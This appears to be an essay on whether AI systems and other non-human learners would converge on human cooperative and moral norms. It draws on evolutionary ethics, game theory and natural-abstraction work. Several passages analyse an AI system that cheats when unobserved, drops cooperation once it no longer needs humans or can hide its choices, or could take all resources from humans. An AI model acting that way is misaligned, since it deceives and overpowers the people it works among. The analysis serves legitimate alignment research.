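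Children seem to begin with more concern for some animals than adults have. In experiments that Matti Wilks and colleagues published in 2021, children aged five to nine often chose to save several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. Almost all adults chose to save one human over even a hundred dogs. So adults appear to learn the strong priority they give to humans. Yet the children valued pigs less than dogs. There is no obvious reason to think a pig suffers less than a dog, but a dog is far more likely to be a member of the household, so this difference is what we would expect if the concern grew out of feelings for family.

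In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that the abolition of slavery and the laws against cruelty to animals don't fit the usual evolutionary account, in which morality evolved to help groups compete and so should cover only members of the group. They propose that humans have a flexible capacity for moral concern. It develops in an exclusive form under threat from disease, raids or scarcity, but people who are safe and prosperous can extend it to strangers and animals. They count the move from a strategic conception of morality to a subject-centred one as a kind of moral progress.

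Their account fits the survey results reasonably well. It is harder to test against history, because the countries that abolished slavery and passed animal welfare laws were in close contact and copied one another, so they are not independent cases. Galton raised the same objection to comparing marriage customs across societies.

### Two explanations, and what each implies

The evidence suggests that this concern is real but uneven, so morality may have a source besides cooperation. For instance, people may recognise that suffering matters whoever suffers, and other reasoners might recognise it too. Or human cooperation may have had peculiar by-products, such as tenderness towards anything like a baby and a habit of applying rules beyond the cases they were made for. A learner with no infants to raise and no need to put its rules into words would have neither.

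The preference for dogs over pigs, and the link between trust and wide moral circles, support the by-product explanation of these feelings. They are weaker evidence against a second source of concern, reasoning, because people who care about dogs can still ask why pigs are different, and some have stopped eating meat as a result.

In either case, game theory doesn't lead from cooperation to concern for the powerless, and some authors have considered what this means if humans are the powerless ones. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law should let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then gain from trade and would have something to lose by attacking each other. In the bargaining example, this amounts to keeping the gain from agreement above zero. The proposal relies on humans still having something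 to sell. If an AI system could take all 100 units, or produce them more cheaply without humans, humans would be in the position of Hume's weaker creatures, with only the system's kindness to protect them.

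## Would learners unlike humans reach the same norms?

The donation game assumes nothing about the players' bodies or feelings, so reciprocity can last under the same conditions whether they are people, bats or computer programs. This is the simplest argument that very different learners would reach the same norms, and it is hard to dispute when the payoffs are the same. But payoffs depend partly on who is playing. A program that its owner can restore from a backup may lose little if deleted, so a threat that restrains a person might not restrain the program. A creature that lives well alone also has less to gain from any partner.

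### Moral claims as claims about cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, argue that moral claims are partly about which social arrangements make cooperation more profitable and more stable. They hold that these facts don't depend on what anyone thinks of the arrangements, and that moral thinking evolved partly to track them. On this view, a true moral principle belongs to a set of norms that would bring a group close to the most cooperation it could achieve, with the gains spread fairly enough that nearly everyone has a reason to comply.

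They compare moral belief to ancient astronomy. People with badly mistaken theories of the heavens could still navigate and keep calendars, because their beliefs followed real regularities in the sky. If the length of the day had varied differently with the seasons, they would have noticed. Beliefs about witches had no such connection to the world. Burning witches didn't prevent crop failures, and a different story about outsiders would have served just as well.

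Sterelny and Fraser think moral beliefs, despite containing a good deal of error, are more like beliefs about astronomy. People can see how their neighbours' lives go under different rules, and they look for partners who deal fairly. Groups with better norms also tend to do better. So if the conditions for cooperation had been different, moral opinion would have been too.

That supports convergence only among creatures with similar conditions for cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser accept that no single set of norms is best, because the best set depends on a group's size, variety and way of life. They also conjecture that if humans had been able to cooperate only with wide support for cruel punishment, we would have judged cruelty differently. Philip Kitcher, whose work Sterelny discusses in a separate paper, defends morality as a social technology, not a way of tracking facts. This leaves even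 more room for norms to vary, since people can build quite different tools for the same job.

David Wong argues in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that morality has functions, chiefly to make cooperation possible and to guide people towards worthwhile lives, and that these functions rule out many possible moralities. A morality without any norm of reciprocity would fail, because humans are too self-interested to go on helping for nothing. But more than one morality can serve these functions. Some give priority to individual rights and others to the duties of a shared life, and the functions don't settle which is better. The limits Wong describes come partly from human nature, so they would be different for learners with another nature.

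### A sacred duty to kill one's brothers

Charles Darwin gave a famous example of how moral norms could differ in *The Descent of Man* (1871). If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He thought these people would still have some feeling of right and wrong. Darwin therefore expected sufficiently intelligent social animals to converge on having a conscience, but not on which actions they considered right.

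Worker honeybees drive out or kill the males when food runs short, usually in autumn. This rule makes sense for bees because the males do no work in the hive, and the colony has to live on stored honey until spring, when it can raise new males. Described broadly, the rule protects a common store from members who take without contributing, and humans also condemn free-riders. But the males can't do the workers' jobs, and humans often excuse people who are unable to contribute. So whether the bees share our norm depends on how finely we classify norms, as it did in the ethnographic surveys.

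*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines aliens whose instincts measure kinship exactly. Such aliens might help their close relatives, cooperate with everyone else only under explicit agreements, and never develop goodwill towards strangers.

These cases are thought experiments, but they show that how a creature reproduces can change which acts solve its cooperation problems.

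### Norms between civilisations

Species with different norms at home might still develop common ones for dealing with each other. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that the cosmos probably contains very powerful civilisations or other beings, and that they may have norms much as nations do. They might come to share values, because technologically advanced societies could have AI advisers and reliable ways to redesign themselves. Bostrom doesn't think human societies' failure to converge so far is strong evidence against this, since their circumstances are about to change so much.

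Learners unlike humans might agree on rules even if they keep different values. Two countries at war, for example, may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. Civilisations too far apart to communicate might even coordinate by predicting one another's choices.

This argument needs weaker assumptions because it relies only on each party's interest in avoiding conflict. But it leaves the content of the rules open, as repeated games do. Bostrom lists several ways to distribute influence, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per unit of energy, and more votes for the powerful. If one civilisation among a hundred controlled 90% of the energy, it would have 1% of the votes under the first rule and 90% under the second. A newcomer could be fairly sure that some rule existed without being able to guess which.

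Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, suggests in *Acausal normalcy* how distant civilisations might settle on particular rules. A practice that is common among them becomes a Schelling point, which each chooses because it expects the others to choose it. He stresses rules about boundaries. Even if all civilisations could adopt one simple goal, they would have to check that no coalition would form to overthrow it, and that depends on how they handle boundaries. But a practice must already be widespread to serve as a Schelling point, so the argument better explains how shared norms would last than how they would begin.

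*What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom's idea rests on assumptions that need better support, about the motives of advanced AI, the rationality and expansionism of aliens, and how far their thinking converges. We have no evidence yet about any civilisation but our own.

### Natural latents

Even learners with different norms might share the concept of a norm. Wentworth and Lorell give exact conditions under which one observer can be sure that another has an equivalent of one of its concepts. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, such as two distant regions of a gas, and let Λ be a variable that an observer uses to explain why they are related. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

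- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, the parts are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to recover Λ: H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Temperature meets both conditions because you can measure it from any sizeable region of a gas, and nothing else about that region helps predict a distant one.

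Suppose that Ann's variable is a natural latent, and that Ben makes the same predictions about the two parts but explains them with a different variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Ben's variable also makes the parts independent, it determines Ann's. Ben's variable must contain everything the parts have in common, and that includes Ann's variable because each part reveals it. The result isn't guaranteed unless each part reveals Ann's variable. Ben could use X₁ itself as his variable, since the parts are independent once X₁ is known, and his variable would then determine Ann's only if X₁ reveals it. The same goes for X₂.

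A society's norm can fit this definition. For example, the models of reputation disagreed on whether a good person may help a known cheat. Suppose that 90% of members approve of such help under one norm and 10% under the other, that each norm is equally likely at first, and that, given the norm, members form their opinions independently. The majority view among any seven members then identifies the norm 99.7% of the time. Questioning seven members reduces an observer's uncertainty about the norm from 1 bit to about 0.014 bits on average. By the theorem, if another observer makes the same predictions and can fully explain why two groups of seven tend to agree, that observer's model leaves at most about 0.028 bits of uncertainty about the norm. An alien anthropologist who met these conditions would therefore need a variable for the norm, or an equivalent one.

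Observers anywhere may need the idea of "what people here approve of", but what people approve of differs from place to place. Similarly, two sealed rooms of gas both have a temperature, but they can have different temperatures. Learning that New Yorkers approve of tipping gives an anthropologist no reason to adopt the norm or to expect it in the next society.

We could treat whole societies as the parts. If we could learn from any one society that humans approve of returning favours, and this approval explained what the societies had in common, it would be a natural latent of humanity. But both conditions would also hold if every society had inherited the approval from a common ancestor, so meeting them wouldn't answer Galton's objection or provide evidence about bees.

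The conditions for a natural latent are also hard to meet. Villagers who copy their relatives agree with one another more than the norm alone would explain, which violates the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell point out that many systems have no natural latent, and their theorem assumes that both observers already divide the system into the same parts and make the same predictions about them.

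### Concepts that only students of humans need

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Nate Soares argues against the idea that training AI systems among other agents would naturally make them kind. Participants in the debate over his essay noted that most civilisations would need the concept of a sphere, but hardly any would think of the exact shape of a human body without encountering humans. Those that dealt with humans would soon need that concept too. If "human values" is like the shape of a human body, an AI system trained on human writing will learn the concept, but that isn't evidence about minds that have never met us. Some participants thought cooperation was more like the sphere than human values as a whole are, but they weren't confident, and the human version of cooperation may make sense only in a world made up mostly of human minds.

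*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, takes a position in between, arguing that learners form similar concepts when they have similar environments, pressures and construction, and may stop doing so when one of these changes. It compares this to the evolution of body shape. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies separately, but all three had inherited a backbone, while squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different. The post predicts that aliens of about our size would have concepts resembling tools, boundaries and markets, but would have concepts such as money, smiles and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

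A promise is a way to cooperate over time. Any learners that trade with a delay between giving and receiving need some way to make the second party deliver. They could use deposits, hostages or programs that each side can inspect instead of promises, so they seem more likely to share the problem of enforcing delivery than the practice of promising.

According to the post, concepts can also agree in ordinary cases and differ in unusual ones. An image classifier and a person usually agree about which photographs show apples, but a change that looks like faint noise to a person can make the classifier label an apple a toaster. Training a classifier to give consistent answers at several resolutions brings its concepts much closer to human ones, so how a learner is built matters as well as what it observes. A learner's concept of fairness might likewise match ours in everyday dealings but differ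 in cases that never arose during its training.

One commenter objected that natural abstractions depend only on pressures that apply to every learner, such as the need to predict well with limited memory and time. If learners have to share more than that, convergence is a much weaker claim. Those pressures may be enough for predicting the two rooms of gas, but cooperation norms also require at least that the learners depend on one another.

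Current AI systems form similar concepts. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, describes new work by Cheng and colleagues that related the internal representations of different language models by a simple rotation and scaling. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world* reports that researchers who asked what the similarity scores in earlier studies measured found a more complicated picture. Even if the similarity is close, *An ontology of representations* argues that these systems are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. This matters more for morality than for physics, because the models learn about norms from human writing, which is also the source of those norms.

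### How humans came to be kind

*Human Values Are Contingent* explains human kindness as an accident. Early humans needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. As a side effect, people feel a little of the pain when they see someone else drop a rock on a toe. Friendship, family love and romantic love also blurred into a general goodwill, because these feelings evolved before people were clever enough to work out whom to help. An AI system doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't predict people by imagining itself in their place.

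According to the supplement, this story is a guess and the truth is probably more complicated. Other learners can also use the shortcut if they live among their own kind. The inequality-averse agents in the video game Clean Up used it to estimate one another's rewards, but their designers added the dislike of inequality separately. So a learner can put itself in another's place without caring how the other fares, and the leak that linked the two in humans may be rare.

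Soares adds that there are many ways to get the benefits our ancestors got from kindness without being kind, such as keeping track of who owes what or calculating in each case whether help will be returned. A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* gives more weight to causes that affect many animals, namely repeated meetings and the tendency of similar individuals to meet each other. But the commenter doubts that these apply to powerful AI systems, which have little reason to think that their choices are correlated with ours.

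These explanations are compatible, because repeated meetings may favour cooperative behaviour everywhere while the feelings that produce it depend on the species. Accidents of culture also shape norms. The supplement attributes much of the campaign against slavery to the Christian belief that God made all people equal, and doubts that every possible history would have made humanity as universalist. It says finding that only 1% of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves would be sad but not shocking. The 1% figure is illustrative, not an estimate from data.

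### From acting for gain to valuing cooperation

A cheater needs the concept of reciprocity as much as an honest person does, because he has to know who expects something back and who will hear about it if he doesn't reciprocate.

It is often impossible to tell from behaviour whether someone helps for gain or because they care about returning favours. Suppose that helping lowers Ann's payoff by 1, a good reputation raises it by 3, and others learn of her choices with probability q. If she cares only about gain, she helps when 3q is more than 1, which means q is above 1/3. If she cares enough about returning favours, she helps whatever q is. In a village where everybody sees everything, both motives lead her to help every time, so a learner trained only there could acquire either.

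An agent that cooperates for gain could come to value cooperation itself if its calculations were unreliable. Suppose Ann refuses to help only when she believes nobody will find out. Each refusal saves her 1, but she loses 3 if she is wrong. If she is wrong more than a third of the time, she does better by always helping, which also saves her the trouble of working out when to refuse. Sterelny and Fraser think something like this happened to humans. They call moral commitment "ballistic", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term, because it isn't steered once it starts. People feel guilt or gratitude without first deciding whether to.

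It could also happen if partners could see one another's motives, which was part of Gauthier's argument. Suppose that Ann could cheat safely in a tenth of her meetings. If she is a calculator, who cheats whenever it is safe, she averages 2.1 per meeting, while someone who always helps averages 2. But if a potential partner has a chance t of recognising a calculator and refusing to deal with her, Ann's average falls to 2.1(1 − t), which is less than 2 once t is above about 5%. Even a small chance of being recognised therefore favours real commitment, although it also favours convincing imitations of it.

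The resulting commitment could be narrow. An agent may be unable to bring itself to break a rule yet not care about the partner the rule protects. Partners would also reward commitment to any established arrangement, including an unfair one.

Both reasons for commitment can disappear. A learner that gets better at judging secrecy, until it is wrong only 5% of the time, gains 0.85 on average from each refusal it thinks is safe. Greater intelligence therefore weakens the case for commitment based on unreliable calculation. Bostrom similarly suggests that civilisations' self-interested reasons to respect cosmic norms may depend on uncertainties that disappear as they learn more. And a learner that no longer needs its partners has nothing to lose if they see through it.

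Whether a motive to cooperate outlasts the conditions that favoured it depends on how the learner changes. Genes change slowly, so human feelings can persist after those conditions have gone, as when people tip in restaurants they will never visit again. An AI system that continues to learn from rewards would gradually lose a habit of helping that was no longer rewarded, while a system whose training had ended would keep the habit, whether or not it involved anything like concern.

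A learner might also lose its commitment to cooperative norms through reflection. Soares argues that an AI system that resolves conflicts among its own goals may not end up with the kind ones. Sterelny and Fraser point out that people often know roughly what their moral norms are for, and that this knowledge doesn't undermine the norms. Someone who learns that gratitude evolved because it was useful doesn't usually stop feeling grateful. But Sterelny and Fraser attribute the force of moral motives to deep and fairly inflexible features of human personality, and a learner that could rewrite its own motives would lack that protection. It could also use that ability to make its commitment permanent, and would have a reason to do so as long as it needed partners who could check that commitment.
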